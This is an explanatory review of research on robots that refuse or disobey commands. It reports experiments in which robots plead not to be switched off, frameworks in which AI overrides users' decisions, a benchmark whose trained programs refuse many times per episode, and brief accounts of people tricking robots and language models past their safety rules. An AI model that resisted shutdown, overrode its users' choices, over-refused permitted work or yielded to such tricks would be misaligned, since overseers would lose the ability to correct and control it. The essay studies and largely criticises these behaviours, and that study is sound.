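Switching a robot off is the most complete way to correct it, and a robot that talks people out of doing so stops them from using their main control over it. In an early experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, participants played a game with a robot called iCat and then had to switch it off, knowing that this would erase its memory and personality. All of them did, but they hesitated about three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable during the game.

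For *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with a Nao robot at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. The robot joked and talked about itself with half of them and kept to the task with the other half. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half of the sessions, the robot pleaded with them not to and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

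Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it (p < 0.001). This is better evidence than the first tower experiment because the groups were larger and the difference was clearer. The robot's earlier friendliness had no significant effect on whether people left it on.

People who switched the robot off took an average of 10.0 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. Most of the delay came from people who had met the robot that kept to the task. They took 14.4 seconds after it objected, compared with 6.2 seconds for people who had met the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people had trouble reconciling the robot's sudden emotional outburst with its earlier behavior. A few very slow people may account for much of the difference, since times in the slowest group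 varied widely.

Participants in the previous experiment could leave the robot on without disobeying anyone. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) of the University of Debrecen in Hungary told 106 students at the start that they must turn the Nao off at the end, so leaving it on meant disobeying an instruction. They also varied who was in charge during the task, which for most participants involved guiding the robot across a board of 21 tiles. Participants in the superior position approved or refused each of the robot's moves. Those in the equal position took turns with the robot directing each other. A third group only described a route to the robot, and neither party controlled the other.

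When participants went to turn the robot off, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five people, or 33 percent, left it on. The rates were similar across the three groups, at 13 of 38 in the equal position, 10 of 35 in the superior position and 12 of 33 in the third group (p = 0.78). Őrsi and colleagues had expected people in the equal position to leave it on more often than those in the superior position.

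The participants' position seemed to affect how quickly they decided. Those in the superior position rejected the robot's request faster and accepted it more slowly. The researchers think supervising the robot made it easier to treat as just a machine. This is plausible, but only ten people in the superior position left the robot on, and the experimenter timed everyone by hand with a phone while also operating the robot.

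The figure of 33 percent appears to include people who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching the robot off wouldn't harm it, and everyone eventually did so. A third of the participants therefore delayed following the instruction, but none refused permanently. The plea probably made a difference in Debrecen, since almost nobody in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment left a silent robot on, but the Debrecen study can't show how much because it had no group whose robot stayed silent.

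### Refusals that are too harsh or too mild

A robot that declines an immoral command may offend the person who gave it, or may decline so politely that it seems not to mind the immorality. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) analyses this problem using politeness theory, in which "face" is the public self-image that people want to protect. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of oneself and one's desires, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. A command threatens the listener's negative face. Refusing it on moral grounds threatens the speaker's positive face, because the refusal expresses disapproval of what the speaker wanted. Jackson and colleagues propose that a refusal should threaten face in proportion to how wrong the command is.

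One experiment used videos in which a Pepper robot teaches two students the game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper replies with a question (such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke (such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Fifty-eight people watched all four combinations of request and reply online and rated each reply on scales where 50 was ideal.

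Viewers thought the rebuke was much too harsh a reply to the request for a hint. Their ratings were about 89,000 times more likely if the reply was inappropriately harsh than if it was about right (a Bayes factor of about 89,000). This was also the only combination that clearly made the robot less likeable. The evidence that the question was too mild a reply to the request involving the wallet is much weaker, with a Bayes factor of 2.7. Viewers found Pepper far too polite there, but they had already found it a little too polite before anyone asked it to do anything wrong.

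Jackson and colleagues conclude that if a robot has to err, it should be too mild rather than too harsh. That makes sense if the aim is for people to like the robot. The experiment didn't measure whether a mild reply would stop someone from looking in the wallet himself, and Pepper wasn't criticising the viewers. A person rebuked by a robot might find the rebuke too harsh even if it was well deserved.

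A robot can also seem to accept an immoral command by asking for clarification. Dialogue systems often ask as soon as a command is ambiguous, before checking whether it is acceptable. Suppose someone tells a robot to smash the vase in a room with two vases. If the robot asks which one, it sounds ready to smash either. In experiments by Jackson and Williams, people who read about exchanges like this thought the robot was willing to cause the damage and came to see the damage as more permissible. The researchers later found the same pattern when people watched real robots.

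Briggs and colleagues therefore recommend that robots clearly reject such commands. They also warn against a robot that appears to agree and then does nothing, because this is deceptive and people may stop trusting the robot once they notice. Pepper's question about the wallet didn't have the same drawback. It expressed disapproval, and viewers considered looking in the wallet no more permissible after hearing it than after hearing the rebuke. The simplest remedy is for the robot to check whether a command is acceptable before asking what it means.

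### The gender of the robot and the listener

People can react differently to the same refusal depending on who makes it and who hears it. Jackson and Williams also studied how the robot's gender and the person's gender affect perceptions of a robot that refuses. Stedtler and Leventi cite a finding that men did not like such refusals from female robots. Politeness theory may explain this, since the threat to face depends partly on the difference in power between the two parties. A man who expects a female-sounding robot to defer to him may find its refusal more insulting than the same words in a male voice.

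A designer could respond by making female robots refuse more gently, but that would build the stereotype into the robots and might make their refusals too weak for serious requests.

The person's gender may also affect how comfortable they are giving the order. In Briggs and Scheutz's second and third experiments, women were less comfortable than men ordering the robot to knock down the red tower (averages of 3.0 and 4.9 on a nine-point scale). The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the researchers report no matching gender difference in who spared the tower.

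### Citing a rule or citing a role

A robot can also give different kinds of reasons for refusing. Tom Williams told Mines Newsroom, the Colorado School of Mines's news site, that the default is to cite a moral norm by saying that the action is wrong or forbidden. The alternative is to cite a relationship. This idea draws on Confucian role ethics, in which people's duties come from their social roles and people become better by fulfilling those duties.

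In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two strategies with a request for help with cheating. A robot that cites a rule says it can't help because cheating is wrong, while one that cites a role says it can't help because it is a classmate, and a good classmate shouldn't do that. The second reply doesn't name the rule, so the listener has to work out what is wrong with the request. Some researchers expected this to make people reflect more on their own conduct.

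Early evidence suggests the opposite. Wen, Jackson and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment and found them equally good at promoting trust and conveying the robot's reasoning, but the role-based version may have done less to encourage some forms of mindfulness and self-reflection. The researchers call these results preliminary. One possible reason for the difference is that a listener can take "I am your classmate" as a statement about the robot's duties and not think about their own.

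Wen, Kim and colleagues then ran four online experiments with 316 crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks. The robot encouraged them to work attentively, so the experiments tested moral encouragement, not refusals. The results suggest that role-based language may work better when people can also reflect on ethical principles and practise what the robot has encouraged. A robot that refuses a command usually says one sentence and gives people no such opportunity, which is a reason to cite the rule, at least until someone tests both kinds of refusal over a longer period.

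### Why did people stop?

People who spared the tower or left the robot on may have thought the robot was entitled to object. They may also have felt sorry for it, been too surprised to act, or wondered what the experimenter really wanted. Only the belief that it was entitled to object would give the robot anything like legitimate power.

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they did so, and some gave more than one reason. The most common, given by eight people, was that they felt sorry for it. Six didn't want to act against its will, three said they had been given a free choice, two wondered if it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. These are people's own explanations, and people don't always know why they did something.

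The six people who mentioned the robot's will are the best evidence of respect for its standing. But if people had mainly been responding to its standing, those who had just supervised the robot in Debrecen should have gone along with its request less often. They did so only slightly less often, and researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest effect of standing.

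People may also expect robots to defer to humans on moral questions. In *The Power of Advice*, Hanson, Starr and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge humans and robots that followed or ignored moral advice. People blamed decision-makers more for ignoring it, especially when a robot ignored a human. This suggests that people hold a robot to a stricter standard when it goes against a human's moral judgement, though it doesn't mean they would blame a robot for refusing an immoral order.

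Sympathy is a better-supported explanation. In the first tower experiment, people whose robot protested rated their comfort with giving the order at 5.0 out of 9, compared with 8.5 for people whose robot didn't. But those who had the tower toppled weren't significantly more comfortable than those who spared it, so discomfort alone doesn't explain who stopped. Horstmann and colleagues likewise found that people liked the chatty robot more but were no more likely to leave it on.

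People can feel sympathy for a robot and still hurt it when a person in authority insists. Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the learner, who receives electric shocks for wrong answers. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but all of them gave it the maximum shock, compared with 40 percent in the corresponding version with a human learner.

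Őrsi and colleagues found that people who felt more tension after the robot's request were more likely to leave it on. This may not reflect sympathy, because the questionnaire's items on tension included being very unsure whether to turn the robot off and finding it hard to choose between the robot and the experimenter. Someone who left the robot on because she couldn't decide would score high on both items, whether or not she felt sorry for it.

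In the Debrecen interviews, 51 of the 106 participants expressed surprise, which is also consistent with the long delays after the unemotional robot's outburst in Germany. Surprise explains a ten-second delay better than it explains a decision to leave the robot on, because Horstmann and colleagues' participants had a couple of minutes before the experimenter returned. The tower robot's second and third objections also can't have been as surprising as the first.

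Doubt about what the experimenter wanted could explain much more. The instructions for the tower task required people to topple only one tower. The robot also asked people to be careful around its tower while the experimenter was positioning it, so they could reasonably assume that they were allowed to leave the tower alone. In Germany, participants disagreed about whether the loudspeaker announcement was a request or gave them a free choice. In Debrecen, some people asked the experimenter what to do when the robot pleaded. Participants in any of these studies might have suspected that the robot's plea was the real test.

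In Germany, 41 of the 42 people whose robot stayed silent switched it off after hearing the same announcement, so doubt can't be the whole explanation. The plea must at least have changed how people understood the announcement. Sympathy and doubt together seem to explain the results best. People who felt sorry for the robot may have been glad of an excuse to spare it. There is less evidence that they thought it had a right to object.

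Researchers could separate these explanations by changing what participants know. Warning them that the robot might ask to stay on would remove the surprise. Having the experimenter repeat the instruction after the plea would remove most of the doubt about what the experimenter wants. The robot could express either fear or a plain preference to stay on. If people still left the robot on when it had shown no distress and they knew the experimenter wanted it off, that would be much stronger evidence that they respected its standing.

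### Does a distressed robot manipulate people?

The robots in these experiments sobbed and said they were afraid of the dark, but there is no reason to think they felt anything. The objection to such displays is that they change people's behaviour by giving them a false belief, or at least a feeling that the facts don't justify. One participant in the tower task wrote that they would spare the tower next time "because it made the robot cry".

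Briggs and Scheutz, who developed the display, take the objection seriously. They point out that the display can upset people, and that people may become attached to a machine that can't return their affection. Time and attention spent on the robot could have gone to a person or an animal that can suffer. They worry particularly about lonely people, who are more inclined to see machines as human and might withdraw further from others. At worst, somebody might put a robot's apparent interests ahead of a person's.

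Briggs and Scheutz reply that a protest can also prevent harm. If an operator orders a robot to do something that would injure someone, a robot that silently shuts down gets in the operator's way but may not change his mind, and he could still do it himself. A protest might persuade him to give up the idea. They therefore ask designers to weigh the harm an emotional display could prevent against the distress and attachment it could cause. Making robots that really have the feelings they display would remove the deception, but Briggs and Scheutz don't expect that to be possible soon.

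This reply is persuasive only if the protest is about a real harm. Nobody would have been hurt if the red tower had fallen or the Nao had been switched off, so the experiments show that displays of distress can influence people, but not that they prevent injuries. A robot can also be mistaken about what is harmful, and its sobbing would then press someone to abandon a good decision. A company could use the same technique to get customers to keep a companion robot switched on or to keep paying for it.

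A robot could also try to prevent harm without crying, by telling the operator that someone is standing behind the door. He could check this, and it would give him a better reason to stop than pity for the machine. Briggs and Scheutz suggest comparing emotional protests with matter-of-fact ones, including one that appeals to an ethical principle. There would be little justification for the sobbing if matter-of-fact protests worked about as well. If they were much less effective, designers would have to decide whether preventing a serious injury justified deceiving the operator.

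Requests to stay switched on are harder to defend, because people need to be able to stop a robot that is malfunctioning. A robot with a good reason to keep running, such as holding up a patient, can give that reason. If it says that it is afraid of the dark, it makes itself harder to correct without telling the person anything useful.

The tower robot also gave in after three refusals, regardless of the order's consequences. That is reasonable when the order is to knock down a tower of cans, but not when it is to injure someone, because anyone could make the robot obey by repeating the order. How firmly a robot refuses should depend on how much harm the order could do, and its software has to assess that harm before it generates a reply. In later work, Briggs and Scheutz proposed five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it, and only the last is about whether the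 action is morally permissible.

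## Models and systems that decide which commands a robot accepts

In the protest experiments, a hidden experimenter decided when the robot objected. An autonomous robot needs software to make that decision. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) describe software that applies their five conditions to commands given to a Nao robot. They start from what linguists call felicity conditions, which must hold before it makes sense to accept a request.

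### Five tests for a command

The examples in the right-hand column apply the five tests to a hospital delivery robot.

| Test | Question | When a delivery robot would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to do this? | A nurse asks it to change a dressing |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to? | The lift is out of order |
| Priority and timing | Can it do this right now? | It is already taking blood to an operating theatre |
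| Social role and obligation | Does its role oblige it to do this for this person? | A visitor sends it for coffee |
| Permissibility | Would doing this violate a norm? | Someone tells it to park in front of a fire exit |

Most earlier systems could give only the first two kinds of reason. Briggs and colleagues explain why the fourth is also necessary. A robot with no information about whom it works for may follow any stranger who says "Please follow me." A care-home robot that has this information but none about its current duties may leave the common room to help one resident when it should have stayed.

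Briggs and Scheutz's software recognises two ranks of people. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do anything except a reserved set of actions, which only an administrator can order. This encodes what French and Raven call legitimate power. The robot accepts a task if it is obliged to do it and not permitted to decline. In the demonstration, it is permitted to decline only unsafe actions, meaning those that might harm somebody or the robot.

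A robot with this software always declines a command when the rule permits it to, whereas a firefighter who is permitted to stay out of a burning building may still go in. The rule also doesn't account for how likely or serious the harm is, so a small risk of a scratch counts as much as a large risk of death.

### At the edge of the table

In the best-known demonstration, a Nao robot standing on a table sits down and stands up when told to. When the researcher tells it to walk forward, it replies that it can't because there is "no support ahead". He repeats the order, and it objects that walking forward is unsafe. He says, "I will catch you." The robot accepts this, and when he gives the order a third time, it walks off the table and he catches it.

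The two refusals have different causes. When the first order arrives, the software has no information about danger, so it accepts the task and begins the walking routine. The routine switches on the robot's sonar, finds nothing to stand on and stops, and the robot reports that the action has failed. The failure also adds a new fact to the robot's memory. This fact triggers a safety rule that moving forward with no support ahead might harm the robot, unless there is an exception. The second order therefore fails the permissibility test before the robot tries to move. The promise to catch the robot counts as an exception.

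According to the paper, the researchers wrote the rule about edges with a place for exceptions, and wrote by hand the functions that produce the robot's explanations. ZME Science marvelled that the robot didn't have "these exact conditions preprogrammed", which suggests a more capable robot than the paper describes.

In another demonstration, the robot refuses to walk into a wall that the person knows isn't solid (Ackerman, *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*). When the person tells it to turn off its obstacle detection, it answers, "You are not authorized to do that" (Armbrecht, 2015). The Next Web (2015) attributes this refusal to the person's lack of authority or trust. In a third video, someone with the necessary trust makes the same request and the robot agrees (ZME Science). The robot knows how to disable the sensor and is able to, so its answer depends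 on the fourth test.

Switching off obstacle detection and supplying an exception to the rule about edges both get the robot to ignore a hazard. Only an authorised person can do the first, but the published rule doesn't restrict who can do the second. The robot also couldn't check whether the promise to catch it was true, and Briggs and Scheutz admit in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. One remedy would be to require as much authority for a safety exception as for switching off obstacle detection.

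The tests also depend on what the robot knows. In another of Briggs and Scheutz's examples, a distracted owner tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, not realising that the robot is still in the kitchen, and it pours the oil onto a hot stove. The robot knows how to pour and is able to, and its owner has the right to ask. Unless somebody has given it a rule about oil and hot surfaces, the command passes all five tests. They present their demonstrations as proof of concept and report no trials with participants. The demonstrations show that the logic can run on a robot, but not how often it would make the right decision.

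### Who may overrule a refusal

Slavkovik and colleagues describe a life cycle for commands that continues after a refusal. The robot checks whether the task is feasible, then whether it is safe, whether it violates a norm and whether it would be inefficient. For example, a cleaning robot might refuse to clean up a spill because another robot is due to clean that floor, which would make the task inefficient. If the command fails any check, the robot refuses and gives its reasons. The person can then try to override the refusal, which makes the robot consider the command again.

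When a robot refuses a command, its explanation must fit its reason for refusing. If a task proves impossible, the robot should report what it tried and what happened. A refusal on safety grounds needs a safety analysis. If the refusal is based on a norm, the robot should explain the norm and its purpose. Whether the person can override the refusal also depends on the reason.

| Reason for refusing | Can the person override it? | Example |
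|---|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | No | There is no food in the house to make a sandwich |
| It endangers the person giving the command | Yes | A surgeon wants a risky approach that she considers necessary |
| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No | An industrial robot would put nearby workers at risk |
| It endangers the robot | Only in an emergency | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road |
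| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn |
| It is inefficient | Only in an emergency | Another robot is due to clean up the spill |

The second row conflicts with another part of the paper. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when a driver is running a red light, and they say the owner should have no choice. Presumably the cases differ because the surgeon understands the risk she is taking, while the owner doesn't know about the car. If so, a person should be able to override a robot's refusal only after the robot has told her about the danger and she has had a chance to consider it.

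The fifth row is harder to accept. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that machines are tools that extend a person's will, so a person who understands that a command breaks a norm, and assumes liability, should be able to insist on it. Their best example is a passenger who needs to reach a hospital and forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. A robot's information about the law can also be wrong, and some laws are bad.

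But they forbid people to override refusals that protect the surroundings because the workers nearby can't consent to the risk. Many people harmed by illegal or unethical commands can't consent either. In one of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails, which trick recipients into giving up passwords or money. Under the table's rules, a factory manager couldn't override a robot's refusal to swing a load past a worker's head, but he could override its refusal to try to empty the worker's bank account.

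Having the user accept liability doesn't solve this problem. Compensation may be enough for a broken fence but not for an injury that money can't repair, and the user may have no money. A user's promise to take the blame also generally doesn't stop a victim from suing the manufacturer. It could even make matters worse in a workplace, where a manager who wanted a robot to break a rule could tell a nurse to press the override button and leave her liable.

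A better rule would consider who gets hurt. A person could override a legal or ethical refusal when the harm would fall on herself, or when it would be minor and easy to put right, but not when it would seriously harm people who hadn't agreed to it. That would allow a careful U-turn on an empty street and rule out the phishing. Slavkovik and colleagues do require a dialogue before anyone overrides a refusal based on a norm, and that dialogue could enforce such a limit if the robot were allowed to end it by still refusing. (Ordering a robot to stop is a separate matter, with legal rules of its own.)

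A robot that questioned every command would be tiresome and slow, so Slavkovik and colleagues suggest three ways to decide when it should deliberate. Designers could list the commands it always refuses, set thresholds that trigger deliberation, or let the robot learn from experience which commands to question. A self-driving car with a threshold might stop handing over control at night after too many accidents with people at the wheel. This might well prevent crashes, but the car could also refuse control to a careful owner because of how other people had driven it.

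### Disobeying at different levels of autonomy

The five tests concern one command at a time, while *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* extends refusal to the plan behind the command. Its main example is a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing she can't safely use. The robot proposes another route before they reach the crossing.

The paper uses a five-step model by Mirsky and Stone. The robot keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, and interprets her current request. It then infers how she plans to get what she wants and checks that plan against both the standing goal and her current one. If it finds a conflict, it can ask a question, suggest an alternative or override the command. The inference is the risky step because a robot that guesses the wrong destination could refuse a harmless turn. It would usually do better to ask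 where she is going before refusing.

The paper also sets out six levels of autonomy and what disobedience would mean at each.

| Level | What the machine normally does | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | A factory arm repeats fixed motions | None, though a faulty motor can make it look disobedient |
| 1: support | A grammar checker suggests corrections | It corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user dismissed the suggestion |
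| 2: occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleans by itself but needs help with new obstacles | It refuses to continue because a small animal is in the way |
| 3: limited autonomy | A surgical robot sutures a wound and calls the surgeon if something unexpected happens | It pauses a surgeon's suturing because it detects bleeding |
| 4: full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot manages stock inside a fence | It crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
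| 5: full autonomy | A digital agronomist runs a farm | It converts the farm to a crop outside its mission |

The grammar checker example doesn't fit level 1. According to the paper, the user at that level still decides whether to accept a correction, but here the software makes the change after she has said no. That is a considerable loss of control for someone drafting a contract.

At levels 2 and 3, disobedience mostly protects somebody from an immediate danger. At level 4, the robot breaks limits people set for it in advance, and at level 5 it rejects the job itself. The paper found level 3 mainly in vehicles, where the goals are clear and sensors report quickly. In 2025, it considered the deliberation needed for level 4 and above to be beyond existing technology. It recommends starting with settings where the robot and the people share goals, and clearly defining where the robot may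 act alone.

The paper also argues that human designers should keep ultimate control. It acknowledges that such a robot disobeys its user but not its developer, who programmed it to refuse. Giving a robot more freedom to disobey can therefore move power from the nurse who uses it to the company that wrote its rules. The nurse has no say in those rules, though the shift may be worthwhile if they are good.

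### When obedience costs a person value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, examines mathematically whether a robot should ever put its own judgement ahead of a person's orders. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. The second robot estimates the person's preferences from the orders given so far, then does what would best serve them.

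A simple case shows how obedience can cost her something. Suppose a nurse tells a delivery robot on three identical mornings which of two wards to visit first. She names the ward she would choose on reflection 80 percent of the time, and her mistakes are independent. On the third morning, an obedient robot goes to the right ward 80 percent of the time. A robot that goes to whichever ward she has named most often is right whenever at least two of her three orders were right:

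0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The second robot is right about 90 percent of the time. It disobeys her third order whenever that order differs from the first two, which happens on 16 percent of those mornings, and it is right to disobey four times out of five. Disobeying her can help only because she sometimes makes mistakes.

The result depends on the robot's model including what matters to the nurse. She may have named the other ward on the third morning because it had just admitted an emergency patient. A robot without information about admissions would treat that order as a mistake and ignore it. Milli and colleagues find that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and more obedient if its model includes extra, irrelevant features. If the nurse's robot also tracked the weather, for example, it could attribute her unusual order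 to the rain and follow it. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a more complex model for designers who want to err on the side of obedience. They find that a robot with extra features still does better for the person than a blindly obedient one.

They also propose a way to detect a bad model. Their robot infers the preferences that make a person's orders most likely. After the first order, those preferences should nearly always favour obeying it. If they favour disobeying it, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should become more obedient.

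Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, since one with a perfect model of the person can always do better than blind obedience, but no hospital will have such a robot. The argument is also based only on the outcome for the person and leaves out how she gets it. A nurse might prefer a robot that goes where she sends it to one that is right slightly more often, because she can plan around an obedient robot and doesn't have to argue with it. Hospital robots also serve many people who want different things, so a better estimate of one nurse's preferences wouldn't settle whose order should come first.

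### A benchmark for refusals

*When Robots Say No* tests refusal in a simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym. A program playing the robot receives commands and a rough estimate of how risky each one is. It also observes the trust and mood of a simulated person, which change in response to what it does. It has seven possible actions:

- comply
- refuse without giving a reason
- refuse with a neutral explanation
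- refuse with an empathic explanation
- refuse and offer a safer alternative, which the paper calls a constructive refusal
- ask for clarification, which halves the random error in its estimate of the risk
- propose an alternative without first refusing

The researchers based the simulated reactions partly on ratings by 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine. Each read ten scenes in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky command and the robot complied, refused empathically or refused constructively. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused empathically and 6.20 when it refused constructively. People rated the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic.

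The ratings are good evidence that readers trust a robot more for refusing a dangerous command than for obeying it. They don't show how people react when a robot refuses a reasonable command or refuses without giving a reason, because readers rated neither kind of refusal. The paper nevertheless says it used these ratings to estimate the social effects of the refusal styles, including refusal without a reason.

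In the simulation, a robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2 percent of risky commands. Refusing whenever the estimated risk exceeded a fixed threshold reduced this to 25.8 percent, with 10.6 refusals per episode. A program trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, reduced it to 0.5 percent but refused 19.2 times per episode.

The main comparison covers four trained programs, first with the kinds of simulated people used in training and then in stress tests with unfamiliar people and less reliable information.

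| Program | Harm, familiar people | Refusals per episode | Harm, stress tests | Refusals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.7% | 14.2 | 9.9% | 27.9 |
| With memory of earlier steps | 1.9% | 16.6 | 11.4% | 25.5 |
| With compliance blocked when risk is high | 1.3% | 15.6 | 8.3% | 31.2 |
| With a limit on violations during training | 1.5% | 16.9 | 8.9% | 30.1 |

According to the abstract, blocking compliance, known as action masking, "eliminates unsafe compliance". The results don't support this, since the masked program still caused harm on 1.3 percent of risky commands with familiar people and 8.3 percent in the stress tests. These figures also leave out risky commands that the robot obeyed without causing harm, so the rate of unsafe compliance was probably higher.

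The results on trust need similar caution because the simulation adds trust whenever the robot explains a refusal, so the finding that explanations sustain trust is partly an assumption. The researchers used the ratings to set about 0.70 as a balanced level of trust on a scale from 0 to 1. By that standard, the four programs produced too much trust with familiar people (0.94 to 0.99) and too little in the stress tests (0.46 to 0.58).

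When the robot could no longer ask for clarification or propose alternatives, harm with familiar people rose from 1.7 to 5.0 percent. The program's F1 score, which measures how well its refusals matched the justified ones, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. A robot that can ask a question doesn't have to choose between obeying and refusing when it is unsure.

### Checking the refusal threshold

The benchmark changes the refusal threshold according to the person's trust and mood, both measured from 0 to 1. Its formula is:

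threshold = 0.5 + a × (1 − trust) + b × (1 − mood)

Here a and b determine how much trust and mood matter, and the result is kept between 0 and 1. According to the paper, low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold, which makes the robot more likely to refuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.2 and b is 0.1. If someone with trust of 0.4 and mood of 0.7 gives a command with an estimated risk of 0.6, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.65. Under the benchmark's simple rule, the robot refuses any command whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.5, so it would refuse this one. If the robot applied the same comparison to the new threshold, it would obey, because 0.6 is less than 0.65. For someone whose trust and mood are both 0.9, the threshold would be 0.53 and the robot would refuse. Under this comparison, a higher threshold makes the robot more obedient, which is the opposite of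 what the paper says.

The inconsistency exists if a and b are positive and the robot refuses above the threshold. The paper elsewhere calls the threshold a "risk tolerance", which fits refusing above it, since a robot that tolerates more risk refuses less. In one stress test, the paper gives a "distrusting user" a negative value of a, so low trust does make the robot stricter in that case. The simplest correction would be to change the plus signs to minus signs. The first person's threshold would then be 0.35, and the robot would refuse more of her commands, as the paper intends.

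The error may be only in the text, and the published results don't show whether it is also in the code. A rule that used the moving threshold caused harm on 25.9 percent of risky commands, almost the same as the fixed threshold's 25.8 percent. An error in the code would affect the F1 scores more, because the benchmark uses the moving threshold to decide which refusals were justified. A program could then earn a better score by obeying risky commands from people who are upset.

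The intended rule could lead to repeated refusals. In the simulation, a refusal without a reason worsens the person's mood, which under this rule would make the robot more likely to refuse again. A nurse who swore at a robot for refusing a reasonable request would find it even less cooperative. It would be safer for the robot to adjust its explanation to her mood, but decide whether to refuse based on how dangerous the request is.

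### Language models and harmful commands

Briggs and Scheutz had to write a rule for each hazard. Large language models, which power chatbots, can respond to almost any request in ordinary language, and some researchers use them to plan what robots do. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models would refuse harmful tasks.

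Researchers told four chatbots that a model would control a robot that had arms, could speak and provided descriptions of what its cameras saw. The chatbots then rated a list of tasks, including 31 harmful ones such as theft, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids. In one version, they rated only how feasible each task was, and in the other they also rated whether it was acceptable.

HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, rated harmful tasks acceptable ten times, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 eight times, Google's Gemini three times and Microsoft's Copilot once. The only harmful task all four chatbots accepted was moving people's mobility aids out of reach without permission, which could leave someone unable to get out of a chair.

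The wording of a command strongly affected whether the chatbots accepted it. All four rejected a task called "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes, which describes such an act without naming it. This is a serious weakness in a robot because people who give harmful orders rarely name the harm.

Azeem and colleagues also count it as a failure if a chatbot rates a harmful task feasible. That standard is less convincing, because a robot can know how to steal a purse and still refuse to do it. Of the five tests, feasibility covers knowledge and capacity, while acceptability covers permissibility. When the list asked only about feasibility, a chatbot could reject a task only by calling it impossible. The chatbots stopped more of the harmful tasks when the list also asked about acceptability, which suggests that designers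 should have a model consider permission explicitly.

The researchers treat a single failure as enough to make a system unsafe, as engineers would with a critical part of a new aircraft. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to put a model in charge of a robot. But they ran each version of the list only once per chatbot, and no robot carried out any of the tasks. The counts are therefore a poor estimate of how often a robot would do harm.

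These chatbots date from December 2023, and the companies have since replaced the models behind them, so the counts can't show whether a current model would accept the same tasks. Anyone choosing a model for a robot would need to run the tests again, preferably several times and with the harmful requests described in different ways.

A newer model may refuse more often and still be open to manipulation. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* notes that people get past language models' safeguards by presenting a harmful request as a hypothetical or as part of a script. It also warns that someone could exploit a system's ability to disobey by persuading it to ignore its own safety rules, and proposes a second layer of protection against this. The promise to catch the Nao worked in a similar way, since the robot could not tell whether the new information was true.

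Briggs and colleagues argue that a robot needs an explicit representation of its principles, because a system that has only learned from examples can't cite the principle behind a refusal. They describe designs in which a separate program checks the actions that another system proposes and can veto them. Such a design would suit a robot that delivers medication in a hospital. A language model could work out what a nurse means by "the usual for bed nine", and a simpler program could check her badge before opening a drawer. Someone without the right badge might still get the model to approve a request for another patient's pills, but the program would not open the drawer.

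## Studies in hospitals, care and public places

A hospital's existing ranks, budgets and habits help determine who benefits from a robot. Researchers have observed robots at work in hospitals, tested prototypes in training exercises and asked staff what they would want a robot to do. The answers show what staff hope for or fear, but staff may behave differently when a robot is actually present.

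### Whose work a delivery robot interrupts

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot. They used ethnography, which involves spending time with people at work to understand what they do. Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions, and the robot fitted in much better on the post-partum unit, where mothers recover after giving birth.

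Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, attributes the difference partly to who loaded the robot. On the post-partum unit, a maintenance worker who didn't have to transport patients was always around to load the linen. Critical situations were also less common there, and staff had fewer things to do at once. The team came to see the robot as a useful colleague, but the maintenance worker did much of the work that made it useful. On a ward where nobody is free to load it, the robot adds a task for busy staff.

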